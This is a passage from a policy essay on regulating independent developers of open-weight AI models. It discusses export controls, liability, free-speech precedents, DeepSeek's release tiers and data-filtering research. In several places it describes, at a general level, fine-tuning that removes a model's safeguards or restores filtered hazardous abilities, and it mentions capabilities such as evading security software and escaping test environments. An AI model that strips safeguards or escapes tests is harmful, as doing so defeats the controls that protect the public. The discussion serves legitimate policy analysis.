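American state laws are even further from binding independent developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to people who have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, so someone who modifies a model doesn't have to count the computation others used to train the original. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law, and Illinois's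 SB 315 also addresses large developers of frontier models. Unlike the White House accord, the California and New York laws carry penalties. But they mainly require disclosure, so even a company they cover may release a model as quickly as it likes once it has published the required documents.

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but a threshold low enough to cover someone who adapts a model for fraud could also cover a hospital that adapts the same model to its own records, because the hospital may use just as much computation. Computation is a reasonable guide to danger when a developer trains a model from scratch, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models. It is a poor guide for a derivative, which inherits most of its capability from the parent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance isn't equipped for modifications that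 bypass a published model's safeguards.

### Crimes at any size

Criminal law can apply without a threshold. The British government introduced a Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025 with an offence aimed at AI tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies such a tool, whether a teenager with one graphics card or a company, and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

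Most related offences cover the images rather than the tools used to make them. Britain has long punished people who make or possess abuse images, including computer-generated ones. In the United States, the criminal part of the Take It Down Act has been in force since May 2025. It punishes people who knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI, but it doesn't forbid publishing the model that made them. Prosecutors under such laws have to wait for somebody to use the tool. An offence that covers the tool itself lets them act earlier, as staged release would require.

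Legislators can define this tool fairly easily because almost everything it is meant to produce is already illegal. It has no lawful market, so they don't have to weigh its benefits against its harms. Prosecutors can often show what a model is for from its training images, name and advertising. Even so, the British government had to allow legitimate testing, and in November 2025 it proposed letting authorised organisations check whether ordinary image models could produce abuse material, because testers would otherwise have risked breaking the law.

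A model that finds flaws in software is much harder to define as contraband, because the people who defend a hospital's computers need it to do exactly what an attacker would want. Legislators could ban models "capable of serious harm", but a developer would have to guess how a court might later interpret those words.

Britain has tried to handle dual-use hacking tools by looking at the maker's state of mind. Since 2008 the Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to supply a program intending that someone use it for a computer offence, or believing that someone is likely to. The law covers independent developers and programs of any size. But a developer who sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated, the hardest kind to bind, doesn't hold the belief that the offence requires. Removing that requirement would catch this developer, but also security researchers who publish tools for defenders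 knowing that criminals can get them too.

### Export controls

Export control is the only American power that has already shut off a leading model. In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with further safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

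Lawyers disagree about whether export rules fit a hosted model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as an open question whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the rules were written for one party sending an identifiable item to another. Uploading weights looks more like a traditional export, since a file crosses the border. But American export rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered only unpublished model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained on a Lawfare podcast. Publishing the weights would have taken a model outside the rule, which the Trump administration rescinded that May.

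If the government dropped that exception and required licences for publishing weights, it would effectively ban independent developers from publishing without permission, because they are even less able than Anthropic to check who is foreign. An analysis in Just Security argues that identity checks would destroy the openness that makes such models useful while doing little about misuse at home.

Khawam is more hopeful and thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The supply of computing power may be one such chokepoint. Since 19 November 2026, operators of certain data centres outside China have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The amount is about 750 H100 chips, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей,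 по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters reporting. Existing operators got 90 days to obtain permission. Some must have it by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Early reports suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the bureau in charge will decide licences case by case. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November date for a flagship model, but that delay is poor evidence about the rule. The model was already late, partly because American companies had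 become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

None of this would hinder someone making a derivative model. At a typical rate, 750 H100s could complete the 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the earlier example in under four minutes. The rule may delay the next model that an independent developer could modify, but it does not affect the weights already available.

### China's draft rules

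China could use export controls to restrict the weights themselves. On 16 October 2026, two of its ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. They took comments until 15 November and were to issue a final version afterwards, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026).

The draft would require a licence to export the weights or unpublished core technology of a leading model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rule covers a model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or use. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold and that four had passed the parameter threshold. A company could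 stay below the parameter threshold by designing a smaller model.

Some of the draft's outright prohibitions depend on what a system can do, whatever its size. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading security software and escaping from test environments. Such a rule could cover a small derivative that no compute threshold would reach. However, the model's maker would have to run demanding tests to find out whether exporting it was legal, and an amateur might lack both the equipment and the skill.

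The draft also exempts technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. An independent developer who modifies weights that anyone can download therefore has a good chance of falling outside the controls, especially since the state can hardly make the original model secret again. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies an unwelcome incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

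Yet the proposal may have changed behaviour before taking effect. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of theirs (Moonshot's was Kimi K3.1 Pro). Beijing had sent other signals about AI risk, and the companies had their own reasons for caution, so nobody can say how much the proposal contributed. Beijing can easily enforce its rules against all three companies.

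### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Foreign developers are harder for the law to reach. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. American officials accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of training on restricted Nvidia chips. On 22 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that Chinese companies conducting "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" could face sanctions and be placed on the Entity List (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). A company on that list can't get American technology unless its supplier has a licence. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

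Moonshot AI said in a statement that such a far-reaching technology grows best in a broad and open ecosystem, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. It has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. China's commerce ministry called the American threats baseless and promised to protect the country's companies.

This was only a partial test of deterrence, because Bessent had threatened punishment for copying American models and, in the same statement, supported open-source AI. Keeping K3's weights private would not have cleared Moonshot of the accusation. But the episode shows how little time a government may have to act. The weights were released eleven days after the launch, and no sanction could retrieve them after that. In September, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the United States was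 considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American hosts of Chinese models liable. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, the additions made on 23 November included an Alibaba subsidiary and several companies in South-East Asia, but not Moonshot.

An independent developer who already owns a suitable computer would have less to fear from the Entity List than Moonshot does. Financial sanctions can do more damage to an individual, as they did to the developers of Tornado Cash, a free program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The US Treasury sanctioned the program in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it. GitHub took down the code for a time and suspended the developers' accounts, but the program ran on a public network and kept working. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled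 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, since nobody owned or controlled the core of the program, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. Prosecutors could not shut the program down either, but they could punish the developers they identified. A Dutch court sentenced one to more than five years in prison, and an American jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

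### Free speech and the right to publish

The United States has also tried to stop individuals from publishing software, and the courts made this difficult. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting files and email, and it spread abroad over the internet. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which people in other countries could buy and scan.

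Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, together with its source code. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued to challenge the licensing rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999, by two votes to one, that source code could be protected speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered applicants no proper review by a court.

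The court cancelled the panel's opinion in Bernstein's case when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before those judges could decide. Hoefer takes the aftermath of the encryption lawsuits to have settled that governments may control intangible code. But the constitutional question was less settled than that, since Bernstein's case never produced a final ruling on it.

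A law that made independent developers wait for approval before uploading a model would look much like the one Bernstein fought. Legislators could answer the panel's objections, and improve the law's chances of surviving a challenge, by publishing exact criteria, limiting the delay to a few weeks, and making the government go to court if it wanted longer. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building such protections into any licensing system.

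Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because programmers read code, but nobody learns much from reading trillions of numbers. Even code isn't completely protected. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking films on DVD was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

The constitutional objection is strongest for findings written in ordinary language. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It abandoned the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. American law is therefore least able to delay the work that independents need the least equipment to publish. Other democracies give their legislatures more room to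 restrict publication, but a developer can publish from the United States and readers elsewhere can download the result.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability leaves people free to publish but makes them pay if they cause harm. It avoids most of the problems of prior restraint and doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous. A developer who expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test a model, delay its release or give defenders early access.

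In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans analyses how liability and early access might work together. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. A defender-first window gives the bank time to search before the attacker can start. The bank's liability for harm from a break-in determines how much effort it puts into searching.

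Gans finds that partial liability for the bank can be better than full liability, even when there is a window in which the attacker is shut out of the model. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws has a reason to hurry. Suppose that raising the bank's liability from half the harm to all of it leads the bank to spend another $3 million on defence, but expected harm falls by only $2 million because the attacker speeds up. Full liability then costs more than it saves. A longer window lets the bank do more of its work before the attacker gains access, and if the window is long enough, full liability becomes best. But a long window also delays everyone else's access to a useful tool. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, depending on how valuable general access is.

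These results hold when the bank starts with few flaws and both sides behave as the equilibrium in Gans's model predicts. They also depend on someone being able to deny the attacker access to the AI model until the window closes. If an independent developer publishes an equivalent AI model halfway through, the bank loses the rest of its time. In Gans's model the defender pays, so the results support making banks responsible for their own software, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if victims could sue whoever released the AI model.

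Suing an independent developer runs into a problem that the economist Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People can't pay more than they own, so any harm beyond that doesn't affect their decisions. Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of harm given that spending, and h the size of the harm. The best spending for society minimises x + p(x)h, but a developer with assets y less than h will minimise x + p(x)y.

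Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and $2,000 of testing would halve that chance. Testing would reduce the expected damage by $500,000. But if the developer has only $20,000, testing would reduce their own expected loss by $100, so it isn't worth the money to them. A negligence rule helps a little, because a developer who has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Testing would then save them $200, which is still far less than it costs. The developer's expected loss is even lower because victims would have to find them and prove which model the attacker had used.

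Some legislators have chosen not to hold independent developers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and so makes its producers liable for defects. But it exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An independent developer who gives a model away will usually qualify for this exemption.

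Compulsory insurance is the usual reply to Shavell's problem. If developers had to buy cover before publishing, the insurer would pay the victims and charge more for riskier releases. In the example, a fair premium would be $1 million without testing and $500,000 with it, so the developer would have a strong reason to test. But this developer couldn't afford either premium, so the requirement would in effect ban the release. A model with a one in ten million chance of causing the same damage would cost $10 to insure, plus the insurer's expenses.

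Insurance then works only if insurers can tell the two models apart. They have few past claims to learn from, and testing a small derivative properly could cost far more than the premium. An insurer that couldn't see the difference might charge everybody a high price or refuse to cover individuals. Somebody, most likely the host, would also have to check that developers had cover, so an anonymous developer who avoids hosts would escape this requirement too. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed both compulsory insurance and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. The extra damages might make a large company more careful, but they wouldn't deter someone who already can't pay ordinary damages.

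### A treaty that would reach small clusters

The proposal that goes furthest would limit the hardware and research available to everyone. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of whose employees had earlier persuaded Leahy to withhold his model, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it. States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the limit would affect university departments and well-funded amateurs as well as the leading laboratories.

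The draft would also ban some research, including work on more efficient ways to train advanced models. MIRI argues that a limit on computation becomes less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less of it. The ban would also cover independent developers who publish only findings, not models.

Even this agreement's limits on training would miss some derivative models. The example of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is about 170 times below the level at which monitoring starts. The limit on clusters would be more effective, at least for the largest models. Digital Trends puts Kimi K3's weights at about 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer would need 18 of them just to hold the model. Smaller models would fit within the limit, and a developer could run a large one slowly on ordinary computers with enough memory.

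The drawbacks would be severe. Governments would have to track chips across the world, inspect private data centres and find out what researchers were working on. Scientists would lose larger models that might have helped with medicine or engineering, though MIRI intends to preserve access to current applications. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face the same constitutional objections as the attempt to stop *The Progressive* from publishing, and it would be harder to defend because it would cover general improvements in computing rather than instructions for a known weapon.

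MIRI accepts these burdens because it believes that superintelligence could cause human extinction. People who worry mainly about fraud or hacking have much less reason to accept them. MIRI also concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and that better training methods could make the agreement's limits less effective while governments negotiate.

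## The case for binding the few who supply the many

MIRI's draft would restrict anyone who owns more than a handful of powerful chips. A much narrower approach would restrict only the institutions whose weights independent developers build on. Few independents can train a capable model themselves. A company can therefore keep thousands of people from making a derivative with a dangerous ability by withholding its weights, or by removing that ability before publishing them, and nobody has to find, persuade or threaten those people.

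The unilateralist's curse is a reason for this approach. If 1,000 developers each have a 1% chance of releasing something dangerous, at least one such release is nearly certain, whereas with ten equally careful suppliers the chance is 9.6%. Suppliers can also be more careful, because they have the staff and computing power for testing and know what went into the training data. A host can't examine every derivative that people upload, but a supplier that tests the parent model learns something about all of them.

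Supplier restraint affects derivative models and tools that run on downloaded weights, but only those that need a stronger model than the ones already available. It has no effect on findings.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek stated in an earlier account of how its models work that it published all their weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. On 3 December 2026, it posted a policy that sets conditions for publishing its strongest models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a 12-page document in which the company also repeats its commitment to open weights.

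DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area it compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models of any kind, including those available only as a service. Based on this comparison, it places the model at one of three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
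|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading models | Red-line analysis showing an adequate margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

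DeepSeek makes the comparison area by area, so a model could be at L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. Exame (2026) points out that a system can trail the leaders in general rankings and still be worryingly good at one task.

According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek has five red lines, which are levels of risk it considers unacceptable. They are based on a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. For each line, DeepSeek considers where the model would run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek concedes that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that has only begun.

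Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters used in its hosted service. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive without tending to. This distinction is less reassuring for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because someone who modifies a downloaded model can change its tendencies more easily than its abilities.

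At L2, DeepSeek also considers staged release, according to IT之家. Under the policy, approval to offer a model as a service does not cover publishing its weights, so DeepSeek could run a model on its own servers for some months, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to release the weights. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

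TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company may still publish a model at L3 if it has documented enough of a margin. DeepSeek has not announced that any particular model will stay closed.

### Who checks

DeepSeek judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. Some of the people who decide whether a model is safe to publish therefore come from the teams that build and sell it. DeepSeek records the margin of safety internally, so outsiders can't tell how wide it was or whether a model came close to a red line.

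Outsiders couldn't rely on the policy staying in place either. By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and 观察者网 had to use copies saved by social media users. DeepSeek may have been revising it. But a company that writes its own rules can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. 刘 doubts whether AI companies in general will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

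DeepSeek has allowed some outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. Concordia had helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so it was not fully independent, but others could criticise the published assessment.

Few Chinese models have come with even that much. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released over several years. It found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, or about 31, according to Actualno. The figure measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing the companies did. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for such risks, when Chinese companies did not publish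 such findings. The count also gives small variants the same weight as flagship models. Even so, an independent developer choosing one of these as a parent model would usually have had no published results to consult.

### Removing the ability before publication

A supplier that wants to publish its weights can try to make them less dangerous first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October 2026 and promised to publish by 4 November. It removed hacking material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

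Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The filtered model therefore missed twice as many points (19 against 9.5), but it kept about nine tenths of the other version's score. These figures come from Moonshot's own test, and nobody has independently verified them.

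K3.1 Pro also still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so anyone who had the older model would get a somewhat better hacking assistant by downloading the new one. The filtering slowed improvement in the models independents could download but did not stop it.

The best-known experiments on filtering training data concern biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model never trained on text about a dangerous subject would be harder to misuse than one trained to refuse questions about it. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, the collective Leahy helped found.

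Researchers trained a series of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents containing knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. To find these documents, they searched for suspicious terms and ran a small classifier on the matches. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so cost alone would hardly stop a large supplier from doing the same.

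The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the models further on the dangerous subject, as the maker of a derivative might. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge a model already has.

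This resistance has limits. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power can eventually teach a model what its supplier left out. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers included it in a question, so a model connected to a search engine might be able to look it up. The models were also small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining training data.

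Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. A model can be good at general biology without having learned particular facts about pathogens. But finding flaws in software depends heavily on understanding how programs work, and that same understanding makes a model a good programming assistant. This would help explain why Moonshot's filtering reduced its model's score only modestly.

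Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences, is an earlier case from biology. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published it with open weights in February 2025. Its developers had left out training data on viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability.

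Removing material from the training data protects a model better than teaching it to refuse, but only for a limited time and against people with limited means. This still helps against independent developers, many of whom lack the data and expertise to reverse the removal. It would do much less to stop a well-funded group, and one person who restores the missing ability can publish the resulting model for everyone else.

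### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing weights, a supplier would like to know the worst a stranger could do with them. OpenAI tried to find out in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July it delayed the release for more safety tests, and in August it published the weights.

For those tests, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, as a malicious developer would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even these versions did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered as a service and had not placed at the "High" level of danger. They were slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models, but OpenAI thought they added little to what was already available and concluded that it could publish the model.

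This was a much more relevant test than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting refusals. Hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release, as OpenAI had assumed they would. But the results show only what OpenAI's own staff achieved with 2025 methods. Other people may find better methods and use them on the same weights, which will still be available.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured against "a moving target" when it asked whether its model was much more dangerous than those already available. They also object that OpenAI decided without external oversight. Outside experts commented on its methods but had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

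The moving baseline matters more when several suppliers release models in turn. Suppose each publishes a model that is 5% more capable of harm than the strongest one already available. Each supplier can honestly say that its own release changes little. After ten releases, however, the strongest published model is 63% more capable of harm than the strongest one available at the start.

DeepSeek's policy partly avoids this problem. Its red lines don't rise automatically when a competitor publishes a model, and models at L2 and L3 have to stay below them. But a model at L1 needs no red-line analysis. If a less cautious company published a model beyond one of DeepSeek's red lines, any DeepSeek model weaker than that one would fall to L1 for that risk, and DeepSeek could release it after an ordinary assessment.

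A supplier can reasonably defend releasing a model when people can already download a stronger one, because withholding it would protect almost nobody and give up whatever good it might do. But if every supplier reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

The boundary of L3 also depends on competitors, though here delay has the opposite effect. A DeepSeek model of unchanged ability can drop from L3 to L2 if the leading companies release stronger models, so DeepSeek's next model is more likely to reach L3 if they slow down. 刘 reports that in late 2026 Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A longer pause of that kind would make DeepSeek's rules stricter in effect, even if their wording stayed the same.

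### A common standard for suppliers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that suppliers share a standard of tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on what it can do and how well its developer has shown that it is safe. Modest models would remain easy to publish, and more capable ones would have to meet stricter conditions. Before opening a model, developers would need credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and could not justify the release by habit or commercial pressure alone.

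Under the proposal, developers, their funders and the sites that distribute their models would decide how to build and share those models. AI safety institutes and other experts would assess the models and define the thresholds. Governments would turn the standards into policy and prepare society for the remaining risks, for example by strengthening the computer security of power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. People outside DeepSeek would then help set the thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them, which would fill the largest gap in the company's policy.

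For the most dangerous uses, Özcan and colleagues suggest that suppliers might one day give weights only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this with restricted access to medical databases and acknowledge that the scheme would need careful design. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked despite a similar restriction, and a verified user could also publish a derivative. Restricted distribution may delay publication, but suppliers would be unwise to use it for weights that must never become public.

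There is still no widely accepted standard for deciding when to publish a capable model's weights. Özcan and colleagues found none in 2025, and found that developers' practices differed widely. Meta had released its newest models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to concentrate on precautions before release, because they can do so little afterwards, but signing it is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues expect standards to develop from such voluntary efforts towards binding law.

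### The supplier who declines

Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, after minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Ten suppliers with a 1% chance each of a dangerous release are fairly safe as a group, but the group is unsafe if one of them is determined to publish, even if the other nine never make a dangerous release. This is because independent developers need only one parent model and can switch to it without losing much.

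The damage the tenth supplier does depends on how capable its model is. If it matches the models the others are withholding, their restraint achieves almost nothing. If it is a year behind, the others have delayed the dangerous ability by about a year, which may be all that staged release was meant to do. This position therefore depends heavily on the measured gap between open and closed models.

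Each supplier has strong reasons to be the one that declines to stage its releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open release helps Chinese start-ups that are short of chips, because people who download a model run it on their own. It also brings the start-ups attention when they are looking for investors and staff. A company that publishes while its rivals hold back would have that attention to itself.

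Yet Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek all moved towards restraint within a few months in 2026. This looks like the start of a norm among competing companies. On Bicchieri's account, each would find restraint easier if it expected the others to show it too. But fear of Beijing's draft export controls could have produced the same behaviour. A norm might survive if Beijing dropped the controls, but simple caution might not.

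Restraint also comes too late for weights that suppliers have already published. DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 will remain available whatever either company does next, and independents can keep improving them with better tools and more training. Withholding stronger models can limit how capable the next generation of derivatives becomes, but it can't prevent anything that people can already do with Kimi K3. The limit matters more over time, because the leading closed models keep improving while the published weights stay the same.

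If a supplier declines, a government could compel it. Many of the most widely used weights come from China, so much depends on what its government wants. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made China's leaders more confident. They encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster, and also promised to improve the country's AI laws.

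Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials considered none of them unacceptably risky. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster thinks that some observers overlooked the second part when they took the speech as a promise to keep publishing. The Chinese government habitually insists on both development and security without saying which comes first, and Webster thinks it has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

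He lists several reasons for Beijing to leave things as they are. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and win goodwill. They may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also undercut expensive American services, which appeals to a government that resents American limits on chips.

Webster considers it unlikely that the Communist Party will close the models once they could help dissidents, though many people expect it to. He argues that anyone trying to reach a large audience in China would still have to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. The best models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could well change the government's mind, but they had not done so by August, when he wrote. The American and British governments had recently assessed leading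 Chinese models and rated their offensive cyber abilities significantly behind the best.

Two months later, Beijing drafted export controls that would ban some hacking tools, which fits Webster's expectation that cyber risks would move the government to act. In September, China's standards committee for cybersecurity had also published a new version of its AI safety framework, which Actualno describes as the first to warn officially that the most powerful models might get around safeguards and resist being switched off. Neither step is a decision against open weights, especially since the draft controls exempt technology that is already public.

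Even a firm Chinese rule would bind only Chinese suppliers. OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and the French company Mistral have also published weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the US government regards strong open models as a strategic asset. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, some American officials would see a chance for the United States to supply the world's independent developers.

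## The case against binding independent developers

Some people would leave independent developers free to publish even if hosts could recognise every dangerous upload and a law requiring approval could survive a free-speech challenge. They think enforcement would do more harm than the releases it stopped. Their four arguments, about power, outside scrutiny, defence and how to measure risk, don't depend on one another.

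### The open-weights letter

Companies, rather than independent developers, made the best-known statement of this case. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, launched with 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), which called Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signers by 2 August. He saw the letter as an attempt to head off American limits on open weights, which were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

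The signers asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also wanted the law to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal separately with unlawful copying. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

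The letter opposes a state forbidding others to publish, not withholding as such, and OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best models closed. Most of the beneficiaries it cites are businesses and public institutions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy with more signers, includes a few developer communities such as EleutherAI, but the signers are overwhelmingly companies. Many of them would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers.

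Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese weights would be pointless, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

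Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed the fact that recent industry proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The effect on independent developers would depend largely on whether a derivative of a capable model counted as a new model that needed its own test.

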